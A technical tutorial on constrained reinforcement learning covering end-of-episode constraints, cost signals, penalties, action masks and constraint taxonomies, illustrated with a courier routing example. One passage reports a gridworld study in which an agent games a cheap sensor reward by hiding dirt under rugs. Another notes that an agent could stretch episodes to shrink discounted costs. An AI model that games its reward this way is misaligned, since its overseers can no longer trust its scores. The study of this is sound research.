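# Constraints Checked Only at the End of an Episode: Constrained Markov Decision Processes, Penalties and Action Masks in Reinforcement Learning

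## Reinforcement learning with a constraint: the basic ideas and one small example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying them out and receiving a numerical score. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Atari games and Go, robot controllers and, more recently, language models. The score rarely covers everything they want. A delivery drone should be quick, but it must also keep enough battery to get home. Such a requirement is called a constraint, and constrained reinforcement learning is the study of how to train agents to score well while meeting their constraints.

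Some constraints can be checked while the agent works, but nobody can tell whether an end-of-episode constraint has been met until the agent's run is complete. Such constraints are awkward because the agent has to learn from a judgement that arrives after it has made all its decisions. Solozabal, Ceberio and Takáč (2020), in *Constrained Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, treat planning problems of this sort, where an agent builds a solution piece by piece and only the finished solution shows whether it is acceptable. One of their test cases is a factory schedule in which no machine may stand idle between two operations for longer than a fixed time.

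### A courier with three stops

A courier leaves a depot D at time 0 and must visit A, B and C once each, in any order. From D the trip takes 1 unit of time to A, 2 to B and 3 to C. Between the stops, A to B takes 1, B to C takes 2 and A to C takes 3, the same in both directions. The route ends at the last stop. The parcels for A and B are due by time 6 and the parcel for C by time 3. That leaves six possible routes:

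| Order | Arrival times | Length | Total lateness | Late stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | A 1, B 2, C 4 | 4 | 1 | C |
| ACB | A 1, C 4, B 6 | 6 | 1 | C |
| BAC | B 2, A 3, C 6 | 6 | 3 | C |
| BCA | B 2, C 4, A 7 | 7 | 2 | C and A |
| CAB | C 3, A 6, B 7 | 7 | 1 | B |
| CBA | C 3, B 5, A 6 | 6 | 0 | none |

The shortest route, ABC, reaches C one unit late. Only CBA meets every deadline, and it is half as long again.

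The state is the agent's situation at a given step. Here it is the list of stops visited so far, which determines both the courier's position and the time. An action is a choice the agent can make in a state, here which stop to visit next. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each action a probability in each state. An episode is one complete run from the starting state to the end, here three moves, and the trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in it. A task of this form is a Markov decision process if the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, so that the agent needs no further memory of how it got there.

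After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. If the courier's employer cares about short routes, a natural reward is minus the travel time of each leg. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to earn it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so discounting favours speed. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting also shrinks any signal at the end of a long episode. With γ = 0.95 and 40 steps, a signal at the last step weighs only about 0.14 as much when seen from the first. When episodes have a known, fixed length, as the courier's do, the designer can set γ = 1, and the return of a route is then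 minus its length.

### Learning from better-than-average returns

The agent starts out knowing nothing about which routes are short. A policy gradient method lets it find out by adjusting the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the network, a little after each episode or batch of episodes. The simplest version is an algorithm named REINFORCE. The agent runs an episode with its current policy. For every action it took, the algorithm works out the return that followed, and then shifts the parameters so as to make that action more likely if the return was good and less likely if it was bad. In symbols, for an action a taken in state s,

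θ ← θ + η (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the parameters, η is a small step size, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives the action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. The remaining term, b, is the baseline: an estimate of the return the agent normally gets from that state. Subtracting it turns "good" into "better than usual".

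The courier example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose the untrained policy picks among the remaining stops at random, so that all six routes are equally likely and their average return is −6. Without a baseline, every return is negative, so any route the courier tries becomes less likely afterwards, even ABC, the shortest. ABC's probability just falls by less when it is tried than the others' do. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the routes whose probabilities are lowered least become more likely over many episodes, but any single update may move the policy the wrong way. With a baseline of −6, ABC scores +2, BCA and CAB score −1 each, and the three routes of length 6 score 0, so the policy moves towards ABC the first time the courier tries it.

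Suppose the policy holds one adjustable score for each possible first stop and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. After a route that starts with A, the update to A's score is (G − b) × 2/3, and after any other route it is −(G − b) × 1/3. Averaged over the six routes, the update is +1/3 with or without the baseline, but its variance falls from about 6.9 without the baseline to about 0.22 with it, a factor of 31. The average doesn't change because, as before, the action probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so a constant added to every return raises some of them exactly as much as it lowers others. As Murphy notes, the raw estimate can have very high variance, which slows learning, so practical algorithms nearly always use some baseline.

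The baseline can be a running average of past returns or the output of a second network that learns to predict returns. Solozabal and colleagues let the agent attempt the same problem many times and use a quantile of its own results as the baseline. More elaborate algorithms keep the same core. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) progresses from REINFORCE to Proximal Policy Optimization, one of the most widely used methods for controlling robots and virtual characters.

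Routes that begin with A have an average return of −5, and routes that begin with B or C have an average of −6.5. The first updates therefore make the courier, on average, more likely to go to A first and less likely to go to C first, which is the only start from which it can meet all three deadlines. With enough training, it settles on ABC and delivers one parcel late every time. The algorithm is working correctly, but the reward does not include the deadlines.

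### What a constraint adds

To account for the deadlines, the designer adds a cost signal, a number separate from the reward that records violation of a constraint. The threshold is the largest total cost that the constraint allows. For the courier, the cost is total lateness and the threshold is 0. An episode is feasible if it meets all its constraints and infeasible if it breaks at least one, so five of the six routes are infeasible. The task is now to find the policy with the highest return among those whose cost stays within the threshold. Researchers formalise this as a constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes maximising reward subject to safety constraints as a prevalent approach in the field.

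The usual reason for keeping lateness as a second number is that the right penalty for it is hard to find. The designer could fold lateness into the reward, say by taking off points for every late parcel, and have an ordinary reinforcement learning problem again, but would then have to choose how many points to take off. According to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), too large a penalty can keep the agent from exploring enough, and too small a one can lead to hazardous behaviour. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a penalty of 100 points for a collision. An agent may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more than that elsewhere, or if it has misjudged how many points it will lose by colliding.

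A different argument, based on accountability, seems stronger for requirements imposed from outside the project. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a stated limit is either true or false of the finished system, so other people can check it and contest it. "Total lateness is zero" is a claim of this kind, but "each unit of lateness deducts 1.5 points" is not. A designer who lowers the penalty from 1.5 to 1.2 has relaxed the requirement, but the change looks like routine tuning and may go unnoticed.

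A small experiment shows the appeal of a separate cost and the need to interpret the result carefully. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a five-by-five grid in which a cleaning robot has 40 steps to deal with four patches of dirt. The robot can carry dirt to a bin, one load at a time, or cover a patch with a rug. The reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts cells with no visible dirt, so a covered patch counts as clean, and so does a patch whose dirt the robot has picked up but never delivered. An agent trained on this reward alone covered two patches and delivered nothing. Osei then trained a second agent with a cost of 1 for each patch it covered and a further cost of 1 if it was still carrying dirt at the final step, which can't be known until the episode ends. The training reward was the sensor's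 reward minus twice the total cost. This agent covered nothing and delivered two loads. Both agents had the same sensor score, 23 out of a possible 24.

The cost signal was only part of the reason the second agent behaved better than the first. The second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from recorded demonstrations of genuine cleaning. When an earlier version of the program accidentally overwrote those demonstrations, the agent slid back towards the first one's behaviour. Each result also comes from one final policy on one map. The experiment does clearly show the value of counting the cost separately. Osei proved that in this grid the sensor's gain over an episode equals the number of genuine deliveries plus the total cost, so the cost measures exactly how far the sensor overstates the cleaning. The second agent's final cost was 1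 because it was still holding a load when time ran out, which broke the end-of-episode part of the constraint. The sensor score alone would not have revealed this.

Keeping the cost separate from the reward mainly affects how the designer states and measures the requirement. The designer can still subtract the cost from the reward during training, as Osei did.

*ROSARL* (2023) argues that designers should aim for a good reward rather than add a separate cost, because adding a cost gives them two things to get right and requires a new learning objective. Its method estimates, during training, a penalty for unsafe states that leads the agent to minimise its chance of entering one. This is reasonable where the requirement is "as seldom as possible". It fits less well where the requirement is a figure, such as at most two units of lateness per route, because minimising lateness may give up much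 more reward than meeting the limit would. Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to requirements that are not negotiable, and do not object to penalties for preferences. If a late parcel would only mildly annoy the courier's customers, subtracting a few points from the reward would be enough.

Once the cost is defined, there are two main ways to make the agent respect it. Penalty shaping subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, so the agent learns to avoid violations. An action mask sets the probability of certain actions to zero before the agent chooses, so it cannot take them.

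Both become harder when the cost is delayed. A dispatcher could record each missed deadline as it happened, but the agent in the courier example receives only its total lateness, after the last stop. A courier who goes to A first has missed no deadline at time 1, but can no longer reach C by time 3. The total also doesn't show which move was the mistake. Routes ABC, ACB and CAB all end with a lateness of 1, but the mistake is the first move in ABC and ACB and the second move in CAB.

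## Sorting constraints by when they can be checked

A designer usually starts with a list of requirements and has to choose between a penalty and a mask for each one. It helps to answer five questions about each constraint first:

1. What does the check have to wait for, if anything?
2. How early does a violation become certain, and can later actions repair it?
3. Given a prefix (the beginning of a trajectory, up to some step), can the designer work out which next actions still leave a way to finish feasibly?
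4. Does the check return an amount or only a yes or no, and does the reward still mean anything after a violation?
5. Can the agent's program run the check in actual use, or only during training?

Penalties require less of the designer than masks do. To use a penalty, the designer only has to judge whether each training episode met the constraint, while using a mask means telling good next actions from bad ones at every step, for as long as the agent is in use.

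### Why a check may have to wait

Some constraints limit a total. In the second test problem of Solozabal and colleagues, an agent places a service on a pool of servers. The service is a chain of five virtual machines (programs that each act like a separate computer), and data flows through them in order. The total delay along the chain, called the end-to-end latency, must stay under an agreed limit. Every placement adds to this delay, so the total depends on all five placements.

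Other checks need a finished object. *solar* (Andrés-Thió, Audet and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator of a solar power plant that stores heat in molten salt. The simulator is a benchmark for optimisation programs, which submit complete designs of up to 29 variables. One requirement is that the stored salt never cools below its melting point. An agent that chose the variables one at a time could not test this halfway through, because the salt's temperature cannot be calculated until variables such as the tank's insulation thickness are set. Software tests that need a runnable program have the same limitation.

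Sometimes each step is acceptable but affects which later steps are possible. *LMask* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of delivery route. A van with limited capacity can always return to the depot, so it always has a permitted next move. If the customers have time windows, each visit takes time and may put a later customer out of reach. The courier who goes to A first reaches a dead end, a state where no rule has been broken yet but every way of finishing will break one.

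Finally, a constraint may have no written rule. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. Time outside the lane is easy to measure, but the same deviation may be fine at low speed and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. A person can still watch the drive and accept or reject it. A rejection doesn't show when the violation happened, but checkpoints narrow it down. If a reviewer accepts the first 20 steps and rejects the first 40, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40. How long the check has to wait therefore depends partly on how much reviewing the designer can arrange.

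### When masking works

Solozabal and colleagues claim that masking works only when the construction itself produces a valid solution. When feasibility can be checked only on the complete solution, they use a penalty. Both of their test problems contain constraints of each kind.

In job-shop scheduling, each job is a series of operations in a fixed order, and each operation needs a particular machine. At every time step, the agent decides for each job whether to start the next operation. An operation can't start until the previous one in its job has finished, and a machine can't run two operations at once. The mask enforces both rules using the remaining run time of each machine and operation, which is part of the state. Exceeding the limit on idle time instead incurs a penalty, equal to a weight times the total amount by which the gaps between operations exceed the limit. In resource allocation,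 the model rules out servers that lack the processor cores or bandwidth for the next virtual machine, and penalizes excess latency.

This split is sensible in practice, but the time of the check doesn't explain it. Suppose no machine may stand idle for more than 3 units. Machine 1 is busy until time 10, and its one remaining operation belongs to a job that first needs 5 units on machine 2. If the agent starts the job on machine 2 at time 9, that operation ends at 14 and machine 1 stands idle for 4 units. Three separate things are going on here:

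- **Detecting the violation.** A monitor can report it as soon as time 13 has passed, which may be long before the schedule is complete.
- **Preventing it.** The agent's last chance was to start machine 2 at time 8, when machine 1 was still working and nothing looked wrong.
- **Certifying the schedule.** Nobody can confirm that the schedule meets the limit until every machine has started its last operation, because another gap could still grow too long.

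Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks systems while they run, has terms for part of this. A bad prefix is one after which every continuation breaks the rule, and a good prefix is one after which every continuation satisfies it. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a safety property as a rule for which every violating run has a bad prefix. The idle-time and latency limits are both safety properties. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) points out that a monitor can therefore establish a violation from a bad prefix, but would need the entire run to establish that the run satisfies the property.

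How early a monitor can report a violation also depends on what its designer builds into it. A monitor that contains only the courier's deadlines reports a problem with C after time 3, while one that also contains the travel times can report it as soon as the courier chooses A. A mask needs this kind of advance warning because it has to block an action before the rule is broken.

Latency is a clearer counterexample to the claim. In the formula that Solozabal and colleagues use, each virtual machine has a fixed processing delay and each server adds a fixed network delay. Suppose the limit is 20 milliseconds and five virtual machines each have a processing delay of 2, which leaves 10 for the network. Some servers add 1 and others add 4. After one placement on a slow server, the agent can put the other four machines on fast servers, for a network total of 8. After two slow placements, the lowest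 possible network total is 11. A mask should therefore block a second slow placement, even though the latency up to that point would be only 12 milliseconds. If the agent made that placement and then used fast servers for the remaining three machines, the running total would not pass the limit until the fifth placement.

The calculation behind this mask ignores whether the fast servers are full, so the mask could still let the agent reach a dead end, but it would never block a placement that could lead to a feasible solution.

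Capacity is harder to mask because an allowed placement can leave no room for a later one. For example, two servers might have 4 and 2 free cores, and two virtual machines might need 2 and then 4. The first fits on either server, so a mask that checks only the next step allows either. If the agent puts it on the larger server, the second won't fit anywhere. Job-shop precedence and overlap constraints don't cause this problem because the agent can always wait, just as the van in Li and colleagues' example can always return to its depot. The capacity problem may rarely arise when there are plenty of spare servers, but a one-step mask doesn't rule it out.

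A more accurate version of the claim is that a mask can guarantee feasibility if the designer can compute, for every prefix, which next actions leave a feasible completion. Li and colleagues define this as the potential set:

S(prefix) = {a : some completion of the prefix followed by a satisfies every constraint}

An exact mask allows only the actions in this set. For the courier, we can find the set by listing all six routes. The mask then allows only C as the first stop, B as the second and A as the third. It can prevent all lateness, even though the courier learns about lateness only at the end. On large problems with time windows, finding the set generally takes too much computation because the problem is NP-hard.

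Even a check that takes little computation can't enforce a constraint after training if the program can't run it then. *Learning to Place Guards by Reinforcement* (Ševerdija, Maltar and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on the art gallery problem, which is to guard a whole polygon from as few of its corners as possible. During training, a visibility calculation scored the network's attempts. After training, the network received only the corners' coordinates, because the aim was to measure what it had learned about the geometry. Its guards left about 15% of the test polygons less than 95% covered. If the visibility calculation had been available after training, a designer could have masked the "stop" action until the guards covered the whole polygon. This would always achieve full coverage, since guards at every corner see everything, but it might use more guards than necessary.

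### Violations that later actions can repair

The gallery agent starts every episode in violation because no guard is in place and nothing is covered. Later placements can correct this, since a new guard can add coverage but never reduce it. In contrast, later placements cannot reduce excess latency.

*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) classifies a rule partway through a business process as temporarily violated, permanently violated, temporarily satisfied or permanently satisfied. "Temporarily" means that later events could change the verdict. The scheme suits reinforcement learning because it assumes that the process will end, as an episode does. For the courier, "visit all three stops" is temporarily violated until the last arrival. "Reach C by time 3" also starts temporarily violated, and becomes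 permanently satisfied if the courier arrives in time or permanently violated if the deadline passes first. "Never arrive late" starts temporarily satisfied, and the first late arrival violates it permanently.

Low and colleagues assume that violations are irreversible, meaning that nothing the car does later can make an unacceptable drive acceptable. This assumption holds for any limit on a sum of costs that are never negative. It fails when the constrained quantity can recover. For example, a delivery drone that must land with at least 20% battery charge can drop to 15%, recharge on the way and still comply.

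After a permanent violation, the designer can stop the episode, since the verdict won't change. This saves computing time, but the designer won't see how large the violation would have become. Stopping at a temporary violation would end every gallery episode before the first guard is placed. A cost at every step for incomplete coverage would also be misleading, because it would penalise the agent for not having finished yet. It is usually better to measure temporary violations at the end of the episode.

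Masks also have to act at different moments. For an irreversible violation, the mask must block the step that makes it unavoidable. For a repairable one, the agent may violate the constraint as long as it can still repair the violation, so the mask must block any step that would remove the last chance to do so. The drone may fly with its battery below 20%, but not so far that it can no longer reach a charger.

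### The Le Digabel and Wild taxonomy

*A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (Le Digabel and Wild, 2015) sorts constraints by four properties. The taxonomy is meant for optimisation programs that send complete designs to a simulator, but its distinctions also help in choosing between penalties and masks.

| Property | Meaning | Consequence for a penalty | Consequence for a mask |
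|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiable or not | The check measures a distance from the limit, or only says yes or no | An amount lets the penalty grow with the violation; a yes or no allows only a fixed deduction | A yes or no is enough |
| Relaxable or not | The simulator's outputs do or don't remain meaningful after a violation | If they don't, the agent learns only that it failed | An unrelaxable constraint is the strongest case for a mask |
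| A priori or simulation-based | Confirming feasibility doesn't or does require a simulation | Both work, but simulations make training slower | An a priori check may be cheap enough to run at every step; a simulation rarely is |
| Known or hidden | The problem statement does or doesn't include the constraint | A crash can trigger a fixed deduction | A hidden constraint gives the designer no rule to program |

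The taxonomy has nine classes, rather than the 16 that four yes-or-no properties would normally give, because all hidden constraints fall into one class. Their limits are unknown, so nobody can measure the distance to them or check the constraints in advance, and a violation would go unnoticed if every output remained meaningful.

A constraint can count as "quantifiable" even if the check measures only one side of the limit. Le Digabel and Wild give the example of a program that must finish within 10 seconds and that the system cuts off if it doesn't. A run of 8 seconds has a known margin of 2 seconds, but a run that was cut off might have needed 11 seconds or an hour, so a penalty can't distinguish a small violation from a large one. A designer who wants to use a penalty should therefore ask whether the check measures violations.

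In this taxonomy, the final solution must satisfy relaxable constraints too, and only intermediate attempts may break them. A routing method in *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (2026) allows violations while it builds and refines routes, then rebuilds the result with a mask so that every reported route is valid. The rule against running two operations on one machine at the same time can't be relaxed even in intermediate attempts, because nobody could run the resulting schedule and its finishing time would be meaningless.

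A priori constraints differ in when an agent can check them. The courier's total lateness is a priori because anyone can calculate it by adding up travel times, but the calculation needs the complete route. The taxonomy doesn't cover partial solutions because it was written for programs that propose every value at once. An agent can enforce some a priori constraints directly with masks. In *solar*, the tower must be at least twice as high as the mirrors are long, so if an agent has chosen 30-metre mirrors, masking tower heights below 60 metres is enough.

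The simulator doesn't start if a design breaks one of these a priori rules, and it returns 10²⁰ in place of the results it never computed. If that number were used as a cost in training, it would outweigh every other signal, so the program should treat it as a flag that the simulation didn't run.

Hidden constraints are common in real simulators. Andrés-Thió and colleagues mention a helicopter rotor design problem in which about 60% of the simulation calls return no value. In one version of their own solar plant problem, the simulation fails if the minimum distance between the mirrors and the tower is zero, although the stated bounds allow zero. Once a designer knows this, the constraint is no longer hidden, and masking that single value prevents the failure. The class of a constraint thus depends on how the problem is written, and investigating a few crashes may be more useful than tuning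 a penalty for them.

### Five constraints classified

| Constraint | What the check waits for | Can later actions repair a violation? | Taxonomy | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier reaches C by time 3 | Arrival at C, or time 3 | Not once time 3 has passed | Quantifiable, relaxable, a priori, known | Exact mask from the list of routes |
| Solar plant costs at most $50 million | The total over all components | No | Quantifiable, relaxable, simulation-based as supplied, known | Mask, after extracting the cost formula |
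| Stored salt stays above its melting point | A simulation of the finished design | No | Quantifiable, relaxable, simulation-based, known | Penalty that grows with the shortfall |
| Guards cover the whole gallery | Enough guards in place | Yes, by adding guards | Quantifiable, relaxable, a priori, known | Mask on stopping if visibility is available in use; otherwise a penalty in training |
| A reviewer finds the drive acceptable | The reviewer's verdict on the drive or a checkpoint | No, by assumption | Not quantifiable, relaxable, simulation-based, known | Penalty based on the verdicts |

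The driving constraint is the hardest to classify. The designer knows that the rule exists and can ask for a verdict, although it looks hidden because nobody can write it down. Le Digabel and Wild describe a closely similar case, in which a simulator raises a flag if a toxicity level has been reached but does not show when or by how much. They class that constraint as known and not quantifiable.

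*solar* reports the plant's cost as a simulation result, but the designer can compute it without simulating anything, because it is a sum of separate formulas for the mirrors, the tower and the other components. A mask can therefore enforce the budget, which is why it is worth looking inside the simulator before choosing a method. Suppose an agent has chosen a tower and receiver that together cost $20 million, and a mirror size that costs $20,000 per mirror. The remaining $30 million pays for 1,500 mirrors, so the mask blocks any larger number. The mask must also apply to the earlier choices, so that the tower and receiver leave enough money for the mirrors. The salt temperature calls for a penalty instead, because it depends on how the whole plant behaves over a day of sun and demand and can't be computed without the simulation.

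## Writing the constraint as a cost signal

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the standard definition of a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which they credit to Altman's work of 1999. A CMDP consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a probability distribution over starting states
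- a reward function R(s, a, s′)
- cost functions C₁, …, Cₘ, each of which assigns a number to every transition, just as the reward does
- thresholds d₁, …, dₘ, one for each cost function

A policy π has an average return J(π) and, for each cost function, an average total cost Jᵢ(π). The averages run over the starting states, the policy's own random choices and any chance events in the environment. The problem is to

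maximise J(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, m

The courier's problem is a simple case, with no chance events and a single cost function, for lateness, whose threshold is 0.

### Charging everything at the last step

An end-of-episode constraint fits this definition if the cost is zero at every step except the last. If the final check returns L and the episode has T steps, then

cost of step t = 0 for t < T, and L for t = T

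The average total cost is then the average of L. A cost function depends only on the current transition, so the last transition has to contain all the information needed for the check. The courier's final state lists all the stops in order, which is enough to work out every arrival time. If the state held only the courier's position, routes ABC and BAC would both end with a trip to C, but the lateness would be 1 for ABC and 3 for BAC, and no function of position could return both numbers.

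The designer can add the missing information to the state or define the cost on the whole trajectory. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a trajectory cost can express more because it doesn't have to be a sum of step costs. It could be the output of a neural network that reads the whole episode, or a reviewer's verdict on a drive.

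Policy gradient methods still work with such a cost. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that the gradient of the average cost is

∇J_C = E[ Σₜ (L − bₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where E is the average over episodes and bₜ is a baseline that may depend on everything up to the moment the agent chooses aₜ. This is the REINFORCE update from the first section, with the cost of the whole episode in place of the return.

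If the cost is a sum, the designer can also assign each part at the step where it arises. On route BCA, the courier would incur a cost of 1 on reaching C and 1 on reaching A, instead of 2 at the end. Without discounting, both versions give every route the same total, so they impose the same constraint. They differ in how easily the agent can learn from them.

### A yes or no, or an amount

A yes/no cost for the courier is 1 for the five late routes and 0 for CBA. Its average is the fraction of episodes that break the constraint, so a threshold of 0.05 allows at most 5% of episodes to be late. Mestres and colleagues use this kind of cost to limit the probability that a robot leaves a set of safe states during an episode. Their experiments included a small drone that had to fly between waypoints without colliding.

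A graded cost measures how late an episode is, so its threshold is in units of time. An average of 0.05 units could mean that 5% of episodes are one unit late, one episode in a thousand is 50 units late, or every episode is 0.05 units late. On the other hand, a yes/no cost gives the agent no reason to prefer ABC, which is 1 unit late, to BAC, which is 3 units late. A CMDP can have several cost functions, so a designer can limit both the frequency and the size of violations.

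A limit on a count can sometimes enforce a limit on a probability. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting the expected number is therefore safe, but it can be very strict. Suppose each violation lasts 10 steps and the designer wants violations in at most 5% of episodes. Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.05 would allow a violation in only 0.5% of episodes. The argument also holds only if every violating episode has a cost of at least 1. It fails for lateness measured in fractions of a unit, because a policy that is always 0.05 units late has an average cost of 0.05 and a violation probability of 1.

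A graded cost should also never go below zero. If the courier's cost were arrival time minus deadline, summed over the stops, early parcels would cancel out late ones. Route ABC reaches A 5 units early, B 4 units early and C 1 unit late, so its total cost would be a low −8 despite the late delivery.

### Average, probability or every episode

The definition limits the average cost, which may not be what the designer meant. Suppose the threshold for the courier's average lateness is 0.5. A policy that takes ABC half the time and CBA the other half meets this limit exactly, although half its episodes are late. It is also the best policy under the limit, since ABC is the only route shorter than CBA.

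Different readings of the limit lead to different policies:

| Limit | Best policy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Average lateness at most 0.5 | ABC half the time, CBA half the time | 5 |
| Any lateness in at most 10% of episodes | ABC one time in ten, otherwise CBA | 5.8 |
| Lateness at most 0.5 in every episode | Always CBA | 6 |

Wachi and colleagues note that stricter formulations usually lower the reward, and here the strictest one adds a full unit to the average route.

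Researchers often call a limit on the probability of violation a chance constraint, and a limit that holds in every episode (with probability 1) an almost-sure constraint. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, warn that an average limit may fail to control rare episodes with very high costs. An average limit of 0.5 still allows one episode in a hundred to be 50 units late if all the others are on time. A designer who uses an average limit therefore also needs to check the upper tail of the measured costs.

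Limiting the average cost is reasonable for a delivery firm's monthly fuel bill, because a cheap day makes up for an expensive one. It is unsuitable for the fuel in a tank because, as McMahan and Zhu (2024) observe in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a car cannot run on expected fuel. Most of the end-of-episode constraints in the previous section are like the tank, since a factory can't use an infeasible schedule just because the next one will be feasible.

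Even a deterministic policy can exploit an average. Suppose the parcel for C is due by time 3 on half of all days and by time 4 on the others. A courier who always takes ABC has an average lateness of 0.5 but delivers C's parcel late every time it is due by time 3.

If costs are never negative and the threshold is 0, all three readings coincide, because the average can be zero only if every episode has zero cost. Liu and colleagues call this a hard constraint. But a policy network that exponentiates scores to get probabilities gives every route a positive probability, so during training its average lateness can approach zero but never reach it unless a mask removes the late routes. The designer therefore often has to tolerate a small positive cost, and then it matters whether that figure is an average or a probability.

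If a cost can go down again, the running total can exceed a limit during an episode and still end within it. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) therefore lists an "anytime" version of each kind of limit, which applies to the running total at every step as well as to the final total. If costs are never negative, a running total within the limit at the end was within it all along, so an every-episode limit has the same meaning in both versions. The drone that can recharge on the way needs the ordinary version for "land with at least 20% charge" and the anytime version for "never run out of charge".

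### Discounting late costs

Researchers often discount costs in the same way as rewards. This is useful for a process that never ends, where an undiscounted total could be infinite, but it distorts an end-of-episode constraint. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a cost at step 500 counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, of its size. An episode that ends 152 units late at step 500 would have a discounted cost just under 1 unit, so it would satisfy a limit of 1 unit.

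Discounting also gives the agent an incentive to delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stretches an episode from 100 steps to 500 reduces the discounted cost of a violation at the final step by a factor of about 56, without fixing anything. A scheduling agent that is free to wait could learn to do this.

The remedy is to give the cost its own discount factor, as Wachi and colleagues do in their definitions, and to set that factor to 1 when episodes are certain to end. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* studies routing problems in this form, where undiscounted costs add up until the process reaches a final state.

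Using different discount factors for reward and cost makes training slightly more complicated. If the factors are equal, the program can subtract the weighted cost from the reward at each step and treat the result as a single reward. Otherwise, it has to compute the return and the total cost separately before combining them.

### Whether the state must carry the cost so far

Suppose a courier has two deliveries. Depending on traffic, the first is either on time or 1 unit late, with equal probability. For the second, the courier can pay a toll of 10 and arrive on time, or take a free road and arrive 1 unit late. Total lateness must not exceed 1 in any episode.

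A courier who remembers the first delivery pays the toll only if that delivery was late, which averages 5. If the state records only the courier's position, the policy can't depend on whether the first delivery was late, so the courier has to pay every time, which averages 10.

Under an average limit of 1, memory makes no difference. The courier can ignore how the first delivery went and toss a coin for the second, which gives an average lateness of 1 and an average toll of 5. A quarter of the episodes are then 2 units late, which an average limit allows. Achiam and colleagues cite the general result that, under mild technical conditions, some optimal policy for a CMDP with average limits depends only on the current state. McMahan and Zhu show that under an anytime limit, such policies can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even with a single state and two steps.

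Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget to the state. The budget z starts at the threshold d and changes after each step according to

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ_c

where cₜ is the cost of the step and γ_c is the discount factor for costs. With γ_c = 1, the rule simply subtracts each cost. With a smaller γ_c, the division enlarges what is left, since later costs count for less. Once z falls below zero, the program replaces the normal reward with a very large penalty. In theory the penalty is infinite, which forces every episode to stay within budget. In practice it is a finite number, so the guarantee is only approximate.

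The method changes the environment rather than the learning algorithm, so it works with many existing algorithms. Sootla and colleagues also found that a policy trained with one budget could work with others, and that starting training episodes with random budgets could produce a single policy for a range of budgets. This is useful if the limit may change after training.

The method doesn't help if the whole cost arrives at the last step, because the remaining budget stays at d until the agent has made all its decisions. For an end-of-episode constraint, the state should include the partial quantities that the final check will use, such as the lateness so far, the latency already used by the placed virtual machines, or the total excess idle time up to now. In McMahan's construction for a probability limit, the state includes the running total, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 at the last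 step if that total exceeds the budget, so the average of this final cost is the probability of violation.

Knowing the remaining budget doesn't prevent dead ends. Wachi and colleagues prove that keeping a total within its limit is equivalent to keeping each step's cost within the remaining budget, which a mask could seemingly enforce. McMahan and Zhu use such a rule, but note that an agent can obey it at every step so far and still have no feasible way to continue. The courier who goes to A first, for example, is already in this position without having spent any of the lateness budget. The rule is sufficient if every state has a zero-cost action.

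### Why the best policy may be random

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent never needs to randomise, because it can always choose an action with the highest expected return. Under an average limit, it may need to. With a threshold of 0.5, always taking ABC exceeds the limit, always taking CBA uses none of the allowance, and the half-and-half policy uses all of it.

If there are finitely many states and actions and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming can find the best mixture. The unknowns are x(s, a), the expected number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in state s. The average return and cost are weighted sums of these unknowns, and one equation per state balances arrivals and departures. In each state, the policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to its x. In the half-and-half policy, x is 0.5 for going from the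 depot to A and 0.5 for going from the depot to C.

If a linear program has an optimal solution of this kind, it also has one with no more non-zero unknowns than equations and limits. Without a cost limit, this means one action for each state that the agent visits. Each cost limit adds at most one more action. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves more generally that in a discounted problem with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomness. The courier has one constraint and needs one extra action, at the depot.

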